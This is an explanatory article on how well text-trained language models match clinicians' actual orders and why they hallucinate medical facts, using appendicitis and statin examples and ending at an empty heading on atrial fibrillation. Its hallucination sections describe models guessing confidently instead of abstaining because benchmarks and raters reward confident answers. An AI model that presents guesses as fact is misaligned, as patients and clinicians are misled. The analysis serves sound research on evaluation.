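# How well language models trained on medical text predict what clinicians do, and why they hallucinate when answering medical questions

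## Clinical actions, language models and the measures used

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large collection of text to continue a piece of writing one word at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and patients and clinicians ask them medical questions. The models learn most of their medicine from published writing, such as papers, textbooks, guidelines and web pages. Much of medical practice is never published. When clinicians order tests, give drugs and send people home, only the hospital's private files show it. Researchers have therefore asked how well a model that learned medicine from text can predict or match what clinicians do. They have also asked why such a model sometimes presents false medical statements as fact.

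### An example: suspected appendicitis

In an invented case, a slim, otherwise healthy 28-year-old man comes to an emergency department after a day of pain that began around his navel and has settled in the lower right of his abdomen. He has a mild fever and a raised white-cell count, and the doctor suspects appendicitis. Abdominal pain accounts for 7% to 10% of emergency attendances, according to *Clinical Scores and Machine Learning at Matched Variable Domains in Acute Appendicitis*, and no single symptom, sign or blood test reliably separates appendicitis from other conditions that cause pain in the same place. The doctor has to decide whether to order a scan and which type.

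Much of the published advice on this conflicts. A guideline is a set of recommendations for a condition, issued by a professional or public body. Diercks, Adkins and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical Policy* for the American College of Emergency Physicians, tell doctors not to use scoring rules, which add up points for symptoms and blood results, to decide which adults can go without a scan. *Right Lower Quadrant Pain*, from the American College of Radiology, covers this man's exact combination of pain, fever and raised white cells. It rates CT (a cross-sectional X-ray scan) with injected contrast as "usually appropriate" for the first scan, while ultrasound only "may be appropriate".

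In *Diagnosis and treatment of acute appendicitis*, a guideline for the World Society of Emergency Surgery, Di Saverio, Podda and colleagues (2020) say that clinical scores can rule out appendicitis, that bedside ultrasound should be the first imaging test, and that surgeons may skip CT in patients under 40 with a high score. *Not All Patients Need a CT When the Appendix Is Not Seen* reports that Canadian radiologists also start with ultrasound in most young adults with a body mass index under 25. According to *Agreement Between Intraoperative Findings and Histopathological Diagnosis*, the society's 2025 revision of its guideline accepts either keyhole surgery or antibiotics for uncomplicated appendicitis.

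The table puts this advice next to what a clinician might order and what a chatbot might answer. The last two columns are invented.

| Decision | Guidelines | A clinician's order | A chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a score to rule out appendicitis? | US emergency physicians: not in adults. Emergency surgeons' society: yes | No score worked out | Explains a common score and adds up the points |
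| First scan | US radiologists: CT with contrast. Emergency surgeons' society: ultrasound | Ultrasound, because a sonographer is free and CT has a queue | CT with contrast |
| Treatment if uncomplicated | Surgery or antibiotics | Surgical review, pain relief, no food, theatre in the morning | Keyhole surgery, with antibiotics as an alternative |

Differences in practice and the discretion that guidelines allow help explain the clinician's column. About half the surgeons who answered *A National survey of surgeons' perspectives on the treatment of adults* never use appendicitis scores. The choice of scan depends a good deal on the hospital. Dutta, Dey and Midya (2025), in *Imaging in Acute Abdominal Emergencies*, describe many US hospitals that send nearly every adult with suspected appendicitis straight to CT, and some European centres that operate on the basis of examination and ultrasound.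 In their guideline, Diercks and colleagues leave room for the physician's judgment and the patient's preferences, and state that the policy is not a legal standard of care.

### How a model learns from text

Developers train a chatbot in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, they cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next. Suppose the text reads "the patient with suspected appendicitis went for an urgent", and the model gives "CT" a probability of 0.6 and "ultrasound" 0.3. If the next token is "ultrasound", the penalty is about 1.2. It would have been about 0.5 if the model had given "ultrasound" a probability of 0.6.

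The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, so that the same prediction would receive a slightly smaller penalty, and moves on to more text. Dolma, an openly published text collection, holds 2.3 trillion tokens, according to *Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025). The penalty depends only on which word somebody wrote, not on whether the patient should have had an ultrasound.

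A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question, so developers train it further on example questions with good answers and then tune it on feedback. When the feedback comes from people, they usually compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices and scores answers, and training shifts the main model towards answers that score well. Feedback can also come from a program that checks exam answers against a key, or from another language model that grades the answers. Human and automatic graders both judge answers without seeing a patient.

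A text-trained model learned its medicine mainly from written sources and was not trained on patients' event records. A record-trained model learned from sequences of events or notes in hospital files, which show what clinicians did and what followed. Developers can add retrieval to either kind, which means looking up documents when a question is asked and giving them to the model to answer from.

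### Which medical text is public

Research papers make up most of the medical text used to train language models. *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* (2025) describes a training mix with about 48 billion tokens of text from PubMed, the US index of biomedical papers, roughly a hundred times as much as from any other group. Guidelines are public too, but there are far fewer of them. *Reviewing Clinical Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) lists the contents of one well-known medical collection as 46,000 guidelines, 16.1 million abstracts and 5 million full papers, or roughly one guideline for every hundred full papers. Published case reports and medical exam questions are also available in bulk, and developers often use the exam questions for tuning. The open web adds encyclopaedias, patient forums, blogs and company marketing pages.

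Publicly available clinical text is much scarcer than biomedical literature. *BioClinical ModernBERT* (2025) used 50.7 billion tokens of biomedical papers and abstracts, but only 2.8 billion tokens of real clinical text, drawn from 20 public datasets. Hospitals produce large numbers of notes, but privacy law and institutional rules keep them from leaving the hospital. *Federated Learning for ICD Classification with Lightweight Models and Pretrained Embeddings* (2025) follows earlier work in which the same team trained a model on more than 300,000 emergency notes from a single French hospital, which were only part of that hospital's files.

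Jia and colleagues measured the mismatch by counting abbreviations. Doctors write "AVSS" for "afebrile, vital signs stable", and it occurs 10,766 times in the discharge notes of MIMIC-IV, a research database of records from one American hospital. Jia and colleagues estimate that 12 documents in Dolma use it in that sense. By contrast, "GBM", for the brain tumour glioblastoma, occurs 1,824 times in the hospital notes and appears in about 204,000 Dolma documents. The exact ratios mean little, because the MIMIC-IV figures count occurrences while the Dolma figures count documents, and one hospital's habits are not everyone's. The overall pattern is still believable, because scientists publish papers about glioblastoma but not to report that a patient is stable.

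Orders are probably scarcer than notes in training text, since most are stored as database rows and never written out as sentences. Local protocols, such as which antibiotic the pharmacy stocks or whom to call overnight, are kept on internal websites. The developers of several leading models do not publish their training text, so outsiders can describe the open collections with confidence but can only infer what the closed ones contain.

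### Actions, records and reference standards

A clinical action is something a clinician does or orders for a patient, such as a test, drug, procedure, referral, admission or discharge. The health record is the electronic file of a patient's notes, results, orders and visits, with a time on each entry. A recorded decision is an order or act in the health record that a study compares a model's answer with. For the man with abdominal pain, the recorded decision is an ultrasound at, say, ten past two, and the record will probably not mention the queue for CT.

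Every comparison needs a reference standard, meaning whatever the study counts as the correct answer. It may be a recorded decision, a guideline, an expert panel's judgment or the patient's outcome, and the choice can change whether an answer counts as correct. The chatbot's answer in the example, "CT with contrast", is wrong by the recorded decision and the emergency surgeons' guideline but right by the American radiologists' guideline. None of these comparisons shows whether CT would have been better for this man. Studies often report a single accuracy figure, which readers may assume covers all of these questions.

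### The measures, on 100 invented patients

Suppose 100 people arrive with abdominal pain, and a model gives each one a probability that the clinician ordered a CT. The reference standard is the clinician's recorded decision. The model in this example uses only three probability values, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Model's probability of a CT order | Patients | CT ordered | No CT ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
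| 90% | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| 60% | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| 20% | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| All patients | 100 | 40 | 60 |

If any probability above 50% counts as a prediction of CT, the model predicts CT for 50 patients and is right about 35 of them. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a CT order for whom the model predicted one, here 35 of 40, or 88%. Specificity is the share of patients without a CT order for whom the model predicted none, here 45 of 60, or 75%. Lowering the cut-off to 10% would raise sensitivity to 100% but drop specificity to zero, so neither measure is much use without the other.

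F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision. Precision is the share of the model's CT predictions that were correct (35 of 50, or 70%), so F1 is 2 × 0.70 × 0.875 ÷ (0.70 + 0.875) = 0.78. F1 ignores the 45 patients for whom the model correctly predicted no CT. That makes it useful when a model writes a list of orders, because the number of tests it correctly leaves off is almost unlimited and would dominate any score that counted them.

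Concordance is the share of cases in which two sources choose the same action. Here it is 80 of 100, made up of 35 cases where both chose CT and 45 where neither did. Some of that agreement is due to chance. The model predicts CT for 50% of patients and the clinicians order it for 40%, so random choices at those rates would agree in 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 50% of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. Here it is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. If clinicians had scanned 90 of the 100 patients, a program that always answered "CT" would reach 90% concordance but have a kappa of zero.

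The last two measures use the probabilities themselves. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who had a CT order above one who did not, with ties counting half. The table has 40 × 60 = 2,400 pairs of one patient with an order and one without. The patient with the order has the higher probability in 1,791 pairs, and 468 pairs are tied. AUROC is therefore (1,791 + 234) ÷ 2,400, or 0.84, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

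Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match how often the event happened. Clinicians scanned 80% of the patients to whom the model gave a 90% probability of a scan, 55% of those at 60%, and 10% of those at 20%, so the model's probabilities are too high at all three levels. AUROC does not reflect this because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. Replacing the three probabilities with 80%, 55% and 10% would make calibration exact but leave AUROC at 0.84.

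All of these measures describe how well the model's predictions match what clinicians did. The model predicted a CT for 15 patients whose clinicians ordered none. Those predictions count as errors, even if some of the patients went home with appendicitis.

### Hallucination, omission, outdated advice and disagreement

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the evidence or record it should rest on. The chatbot would be hallucinating if it wrote that the man's ultrasound showed a swollen appendix before anyone had done an ultrasound, or if it cited a trial that never took place. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the material the model was given, from extrinsic ones, which add something that the material does not contain. An extrinsic addition may be true,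 but it is still a fault in a summary of a patient's record, because the reader will assume it came from the record.

Omission means leaving out something that the patient's care required. For example, an answer that offers the man antibiotics instead of an operation might be accurate in every sentence but not mention that the appendicitis can come back. Di Saverio and colleagues put that risk at up to 39% within five years and want patients to know it before they choose. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* counts omissions and hallucinations separately, which is sensible because checking whether each statement is true would never catch an omission.

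A chatbot's wrong answer may be outdated advice that was once correct. Before routine scanning, surgeons commonly accepted that 15% to 25% of the appendices they removed would turn out to be normal, as Dutta and colleagues recount. A chatbot that called such a rate acceptable today would be repeating real textbooks. Newer text would correct this error, but it would not stop a chatbot from inventing a trial.

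Guidelines defensibly disagree about whether a score can spare an adult with suspected appendicitis a scan. Diercks and colleagues found no study of adults that met their standard, while Di Saverio and colleagues graded the evidence for using scores to exclude appendicitis as high quality. A chatbot that follows either guideline is not hallucinating, but it would be if it told a patient that all guidelines agree on CT.

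Researchers do not all define hallucination the same way. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, define medical hallucination as any misleading medical content from a model, and their categories include outdated references. *Large language models in healthcare* counts clinically important omissions as a type of hallucination. Two teams could therefore report quite different hallucination rates for the same answers.

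The two lines of research overlap when a model is asked about something its training text doesn't cover. Papers and guidelines describe suspected appendicitis at length, but they contain nothing about this man, the queue for the scanner or the surgeon on duty. A model can abstain by declining to answer or stating that the information is insufficient. Otherwise it still has to produce an answer word by word, and training often favours a guess over an abstention. The guess may be right, but it will read as fluently as a well-supported answer either way. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's advice when they should question it, makes a wrong guess harder to catch.

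## Theory: what text can teach about action, and why models make things up

### Predicting, recommending and estimating benefit

A researcher can ask a model to predict which scan the doctor will order for the 28-year-old man with suspected appendicitis, to recommend which one the doctor should order, or to estimate whether the patient would do better after a CT than after an ultrasound. Researchers can check a prediction against the health record, but they need a guideline or a panel of experts to judge a recommendation. An estimate of benefit is the hardest to check, because the doctor starts with one scan and nobody sees what would have happened if the doctor had started with the other.

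Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, distinguishes these tasks mathematically, using statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs) as the running example. Weisenthal defines the treatment problem as finding the rule for choosing treatments that gives patients the highest expected utility. Utility covers medical outcomes, such as muscle pain from the drug or a stroke, and how much the patient minds them. Calculating expected utility requires the outcome that would follow if the doctor gave the drug, which can differ from the outcome among patients who happened to take it. If patients who go without statins tend to be sicker to begin with, the drug will look better in the records than it is.

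A model trained to imitate clinicians learns the rule whose choices are closest to theirs, without taking patients' outcomes into account. Weisenthal imagines a medical community that prescribes statins based on cholesterol levels alone. A model that imitated this community perfectly would do the same, regardless of how many patients went on to have heart attacks.

Chatbots are a step further from the treatment problem, because they imitate text instead of treatment decisions. They are later tuned to give answers that users like, with a penalty for straying too far from that imitation. If most of the training text about statins came from online discussions of side effects, the chatbot's answers would probably dwell on side effects. If the users who rated the answers favoured lifestyle advice, the chatbot would lean towards diet and exercise. Neither would change the chance that a statin prevents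 a stroke in a particular patient.

Training on health records would not solve the problem by itself. A model that learned to write the plan in a doctor's note from the rest of the note would also learn to repeat the doctors' mistakes. Developers could add outcomes, such as heart attacks and side effects recorded over the next ten years, but they would then face the usual difficulties of research without randomisation. Many statin decisions depend on things that nobody records, and where doctors all follow the same guideline, few comparable patients will have had the other treatment. Chatbot developers can experiment by varying the answers to see which ones users prefer, but doctors cannot assign statins at random outside a trial.

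Weisenthal shows by argument, without an experiment, that neither imitating text nor tuning on users' preferences optimizes for patient benefit. This does not show that the resulting advice is poor. The text that a model imitates includes trials and guidelines based on measured patient outcomes. Doctors also take shortcuts. A doctor may prescribe a statin because a calculator puts the patient's cardiovascular risk above a guideline's cut-off, such as 10%, without working out the patient's expected utility. Weisenthal accepts that a chatbot using similar shortcuts may sometimes do about as well as a doctor.

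In most studies that compare models with clinicians, researchers ask the model for a recommendation but score it as a prediction. They describe the patient, ask for the best next step, and count the answer as correct if it matches the clinician's order in the record. The chatbot that recommended CT for the man with abdominal pain would be marked wrong even though it had followed the prompt.

Asking "Which scan did the doctor order?" would be fairer, though it might not remove the problem. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) reports that when language models pick an example, their choices shift from what is statistically likely towards what is ideal. If the same shift occurs when models predict clinical orders, their predictions will be closer to guidelines than actual practice is.

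### Four causes of a mismatch with practice

A model's recommendation can differ from the recorded decision for four separate reasons:

1. Information missing from the prompt. The doctor knew about the queue for CT and could see how ill the man looked. The prompt contained only his age, symptoms and blood results.
2. Information missing from training. The hospital may have its own protocol for abdominal pain. Naming the hospital in the prompt would not help a model that had never seen the protocol.
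3. Real variation between clinicians. Two competent doctors with the same patient, equipment and protocol may still choose differently, because one trusts ultrasound more or missed an appendicitis last month.
4. A different aim. The model may produce the answer that guidelines support or that users like. The doctor may also be trying to free a bed by morning or avoid a complaint.

A single agreement figure combines all four causes of disagreement, although they call for different responses. A fuller prompt would tell the model about the queue, and retrieval or training on local records could supply the protocol. Asking for a prediction instead of a recommendation would bring the model's task closer to what the study measures. No change to the model can remove real variation between clinicians. When the model and the doctor disagree, the model's answer may even be better for the patient, for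 instance if the doctor ordered the scan out of habit and the model followed good evidence against it.

### The ceiling set by clinicians' disagreement

Suppose clinicians see 100 patients who are identical in every detail given to a model, and they order a scan for 60 of them. A model that gives the same answer every time can match at most 60 of these decisions, by always recommending a scan. A model that follows a guideline against scanning matches 40. The 20-point gap shows only what most of these clinicians chose, and a trial might show that the patients were better off without the scan.

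A model that instead recommended a scan at random for 60% of the patients would match fewer of the decisions, on average 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. Two clinicians from this group who decided independently would also agree 52% of the time. The model that always recommends a scan would match the record 60% of the time, more often than a second clinician would, but a study that treats the record as the truth would report a 40% error rate. A concordance figure is hard to interpret unless the study also measures how often clinicians agree with each other.

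The ceiling rises if the prompt includes information that explains the clinicians' choices. Suppose 50 of the patients arrived by day, when clinicians scanned all of them, and 50 arrived at night, when clinicians scanned 10. A model given the arrival time could match 90 decisions by predicting a scan for every daytime patient and no scans at night. Some apparent disagreement between clinicians is therefore due to information missing from the prompt.

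Current models tend to give one answer. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) put the same clinical cases to 12 models ten times each. On a typical case, 11 of the models gave the same answer all ten times. The study found no evidence that a model's answers varied more on the cases that divided physicians more. Where physicians split 55 to 45, a model would usually choose the same side every time.

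Asking for a probability avoids part of this difficulty. A model that gave each of the 100 patients a 60% chance of a scan would be perfectly calibrated. Its AUROC within the group would still be 0.5, because its information does not distinguish the patients who had a scan from those who did not.

### Why a good predictor of text makes false statements

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that pretraining can lead to hallucination even if the training text contains no errors. Their proof concerns arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from a rule. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the year *The Shining* came out, and points out that a model has to learn such a fact through repetition. Systematic facts, by contrast, follow a pattern. If a drug's name ends in "-pril", a model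 can work out that it is almost certainly an ACE inhibitor, a type of blood-pressure drug, even if it has never seen the name, but it can't work out which hospital ran the drug's first trial.

The proof relies on the Good–Turing estimate, published in 1953, of how much a sample has missed. It divides the number of facts seen exactly once by the number of documents. If 1,000 documents each report where and when one small trial took place, and 200 of the trials appear in only one document, the estimate is that about 20% of further documents like these would describe trials that the first 1,000 did not mention.

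A model is calibrated, in Kalai and Vempala's sense, if the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements occur in real text. A calibrated model must therefore put about 20% of its probability on trials that it has never seen. Invented trials that sound plausible vastly outnumber real ones, and nothing in the training text tells them apart. Nearly all of that 20% therefore goes to false statements. In general:

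hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − two smaller terms

The smaller terms shrink as the training text grows and as plausible falsehoods outnumber true statements. The proof also assumes that each document contains at most one fact and that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others. Medical facts often violate the last assumption because they follow patterns, as drug names do, so the result applies better to names, dates and places than to physiology. *Innovation* (2026) adds that when facts are missing from the training text, a calibrated model assigns some probability to statements outside that text, and that a fixed fraction of this probability very probably falls on false statements.

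Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the theory to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They compared writing true statements with sorting a mixture of statements, half true and half random falsehoods, into true and false. Any language model can be used for the sorting by labelling a statement true if the model assigns it a probability above a certain threshold. They proved that a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its rate of sorting errors, minus a term for miscalibration and a term that is small when there are many possible wrong answers.

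If the training text never gives a person's birthday, the model cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. It rejects the true date along with the false ones, so it misclassifies about half of the mixture of true and false statements, and the lower limit on its rate of false statements is close to 100%. A later paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), concludes that removing every error from the training text and adding many examples of "I don't know" would not resolve most hallucinations.

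These results apply to models that have been pretrained but not yet tuned. Tuning changes a model's probabilities, and GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala say their result does not make hallucination inevitable. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) reduced hallucination by making a model miscalibrated, so that it put more of its probability on facts it had learned well.

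*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues of a stronger claim, that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. They define hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and the correct answer. "I don't know" also counts as a mismatch, so the proof doesn't rule out a model that avoids false statements by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that could do this by looking up the answers to a fixed list of questions, doing arithmetic, and replying "I don't know" to everything else.

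Chatbots have often invented references, a failure that rarity does not explain. Most published papers appear many times in training text, on authors' web pages and in other papers' reference lists, so the theory gives no statistical reason for a model to make references up. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

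### Tests that reward guessing

Developers tune models partly to reduce hallucination, yet finished chatbots still hallucinate. One explanation, from Kalai and colleagues, is the tests that developers use to compare models. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave it partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

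Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, a right answer earns 1 point, and "I don't know" earns 0. If there is no penalty for errors, a guess earns 0.3 points on average, which is better than abstaining. With a 1-point penalty, a guess earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, and the model scores higher by abstaining. In general, a guess with probability *p* of being right and an error penalty *L* earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). A test-setter who wants models to answer only when their confidence is above *t* should therefore set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*).

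| Confidence above which answering pays | Penalty for an error | Average score for a guess at 30% confidence | Average score for a guess at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 75% confidence as 2. The 2026 version has the correct figure, 3.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older model's accuracy was two points higher, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. If each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, the older model would score −51 per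 100 questions and the newer model −4.

Kalai and colleagues showed how this can discourage developers from adopting a remedy. They had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. Errors fell for all four models, but so did accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change. With a penalty of one point per error, Gemini's average score rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

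The arithmetic holds for any test that gives no credit for abstaining. It is less certain how much of the hallucination in finished chatbots comes from developers pursuing high scores on such tests. Feedback from human raters may also push models to answer rather than abstain. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

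The penalty for a wrong answer is also hard to choose in medicine. A wrong dose can do far more harm than a wrong publication date, so one penalty will not suit both. The scheme scores "I don't know" as zero, which may understate the harm to a patient who needed urgent advice and got none.

### What larger models, reasoning and context can supply

Larger models can retain more facts. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, GPT-4o and o1-preview answered more questions correctly than their smaller versions. More training text also repeats some facts that had appeared only once, but it adds new facts that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, the share of items that appear only once stays roughly constant as the collection grows. A larger collection of public text would still not contain most hospitals' internal protocols.

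Reasoning helps when a model has the information it needs but uses it badly. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Models process text as tokens rather than individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted 1. Similarly, a model might add up an appendicitis score more reliably by working step by step. But reasoning would not reveal whether a sonographer was free if the prompt did not mention it.

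Patient context in the prompt can supply such details if someone recorded them, and retrieval can supply a guideline or local protocol. Both should reduce false statements about the material they bring in, but neither removes the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing useful.

A model can also learn to abstain. *TruthRL* (2025) describes training a model with the scoring in the second row of the table above: 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a hallucination. *KARL* (2026) warns that a model trained with fixed penalties can start to abstain on everything. The training method learns from differences in score between several answers to the same question, so if the model abstains every time, the scores are identical and it has nothing to learn from.

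### What each argument predicts

The argument about imitation and the theory of hallucination both lead to predictions that studies of real models can test.

| Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Adding patient details and local circumstances to the prompt raises concordance with recorded decisions | Concordance stays the same with a much fuller prompt |
| Concordance is lowest for decisions on which clinicians differ most, even for the largest models | Concordance is just as low where nearly all clinicians agree |
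| Where guidelines and practice conflict, text-trained models side with the guidelines | They match practice as often as they match guidelines |
| Record-trained models predict orders better than text-trained models with the same patient information | Text-trained models do equally well |
| False statements are more common about details that seldom appear in text than about facts that many sources repeat | The rates are similar |
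| Penalising errors in training lowers the number of false answers and raises the number of abstentions | False answers are as common as before |

A model trained on medical records could confirm the prediction about orders without being any better for patients, because it would have learned what clinicians do, including their mistakes. Showing that it helps patients requires data on patient outcomes, preferably from a randomised trial.

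Any test of the theory of hallucination needs to treat outdated advice separately from other errors. The theory links false statements to facts that are rare in the training text, but textbooks and web pages may repeat an outdated recommendation thousands of times. A model can learn it well and state it with high confidence, so a penalty for errors would do little to make the model abstain. A study that counts outdated advice as hallucination could therefore find many errors about common conditions without contradicting Kalai and Vempala.

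## Studies of practice: how far clinicians follow written guidelines

If models trained on text lean towards guidelines, as the theory predicts, how well they predict what clinicians do depends partly on how closely clinicians follow guidelines. Researchers studied this long before chatbots existed, by observing consultations, counting prescriptions and comparing doctors who saw similar patients. They also investigated why doctors depart from guidelines. A doctor may know something about the patient that the guideline's writers could not, or may be making a mistake.

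### Mindlines in general practice

Gabbay and le May (2004), in *Evidence based guidelines or collectively constructed “mindlines?”*, watched the staff of an English general practice on and off for two years. Lawndale, as they called it, was a rural teaching practice with nine doctors, three nurses and a phlebotomist. The researchers sat in on ten of the doctors' consulting sessions, six rounds of home visits, four nurse-led clinics and nearly thirty meetings. After a consultation, they typically asked the clinician why they had acted as they did. They copied the relevant statements onto about 500 sticky notes, sorted these into themes, and checked the resulting account at a second practice, in a northern inner city.

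Gabbay and le May never saw anyone at Lawndale follow the textbook steps of evidence-based medicine, which are to frame a question, search the research, judge its quality and apply it to the patient. They also never saw anyone read a guideline during a consultation, except to point at a laminated one on the wall while explaining something. The practice's computers gave access to several expert systems, but the doctors estimated that they used them less than once a week, mostly to print information for patients.

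The clinicians relied instead on what Gabbay and le May named mindlines, which are guidelines that clinicians carry in their heads and reinforce in one another but seldom spell out. Clinicians begin forming them in early training and develop them through experience, brief reading (often of free medical magazines) and conversations with colleagues, trusted specialists and patients. The doctors admitted that drug company representatives also influenced their mindlines, although they distrusted what the representatives said.

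One doctor drew on both written and unwritten sources to develop a protocol for heart failure. She started from the local hospital's guidelines, written by a team under a respected cardiologist, and assumed the team had used all the evidence. She added two published guidelines and her own habits. Her colleagues then argued about whether the protocol was practical, whether it fitted their experience of their own patients, how the computer system would handle it and whether it might bring in more money. They rarely questioned the science. Some had assumed she had used the national framework for heart disease and were not worried to learn that she hadn't.

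Lawndale's clinicians did not ignore guidelines. One doctor leafed through each new guideline to check that nothing major in his practice needed changing. The nurses consulted guidelines for unfamiliar problems until they knew the procedure. A clinician can follow a guideline closely without opening it, and the fieldwork did not measure how often decisions matched written advice. The fieldwork is also more than twenty years old and covers two practices that the researchers chose because they were well regarded. Gabbay and le May knew of others where doctors looked things up more often, or hardly talked to each other. Still, *10 years of mindlines* reports that a good deal of later research has confirmed that doctors rarely consult written guidelines when making decisions.

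Lawndale's health records would show which heart-failure drugs the doctors prescribed, but not the argument behind the prescriptions. A model trained on those records could learn what the doctors decided but not their reasons. A model trained on text would have been exposed to the published guidelines, but not to anything said in the meeting.

### What guidelines rest on and what they leave open

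Much guideline advice has little trial evidence behind it, even in cardiology, which has more trials than most fields. In 2009 Tricoci and colleagues reviewed American cardiology guidelines and found that only 314 of 2,711 recommendations (12%) had the top grade of evidence, which requires several randomised trials or a pooled analysis of them. In the median guideline, 48% of recommendations had the lowest grade, which covers expert opinion, case studies and usual practice. Fanaroff and colleagues repeated the review in 2019 and found that 8.5% of American recommendations and 14.2% of European ones had the top grade, so the American share had not risen in the decade between the reviews.

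A recommendation with a low evidence grade can still be correct. But when a doctor departs from one, often neither the doctor nor the committee that wrote it has a trial to rely on, and both are judging from experience.

Guidelines also offer little advice on patients with several illnesses at once. *Why all clinical guideline recommendations are ‘Conditional’* points out that researchers like to study one well-defined option in a limited group of patients, and that guideline writers often adopt the same approach. Many patients differ from those studied. A fifth of the people on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people, have at least five chronic conditions, and trials usually exclude patients at higher risk.

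Other gaps come from local circumstances. A national guideline can name the usual antibiotic for an infection, but resistance to it differs between hospitals and changes over time. The guideline's writers also can't know whether a particular hospital has a free bed or a working scanner at a given time. *Guidelines or mindlines?*, a paper on a kidney disease guideline in German general practice, cites earlier work in which doctors also weighed financial costs, managers' targets and how much each patient stood to gain. A guideline can recommend that doctors ask what a patient wants, but it can't specify the patient's wishes in advance.

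These gaps give doctors good reasons to depart from guidelines, but the departures they actually make may not be good ones. To test whether they are, researchers need to know who benefits from a treatment, and they can seldom know this unless several large trials have studied the condition.

### The atrial fibrillation study

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke about fivefold. Anticoagulants, or blood thinners, cut that risk by about two-thirds but more than double the risk of major bleeding, so doctors have to decide which patients would benefit enough to justify the risk of bleeding. A widely used aid is the CHADS2 score, which gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for a previous stroke. American guidelines of 2006 and 2008 recommended an anticoagulant for patients who scored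 2 or more, aspirin for those who scored 0, and either one for those who scored 1.

Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2020), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, followed about 113,000 newly diagnosed patients and nearly 5,800 doctors in the US Veterans Health Administration between 2002 and 2013. Nearly all the anticoagulant prescriptions were for warfarin. The team dated each doctor's first use of the score by the first appearance of the letters "chads" in the doctor's visit notes. The letters did not appear in the first two years of data, before use of the score had spread, so false matches must be rare. By 2013 nearly 70% of the doctors had mentioned the score at least once. The paper calls such a mention "awareness", though a doctor can know about a score for years without naming it in a note.

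Before they first mentioned the score, doctors prescribed an anticoagulant to roughly half their patients, almost regardless of what the patients would have scored. The team compared each doctor's prescribing in the five years before the first mention with the five years from then on, adjusting for the general trend. The prescribing rate fell by 4.7 percentage points for patients who scored 0 or 1. It rose by 1.7 points for those who scored 2 or more, but the standard error was 1.1, so the rise may be due to chance. Ignorance of the guideline explains only a small part of doctors' departures from it. Doctors who had mentioned the score still departed from the guideline in more than 40% of cases, and few doctors followed it for as many as 80% of their patients.

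#### The first answer: mostly error

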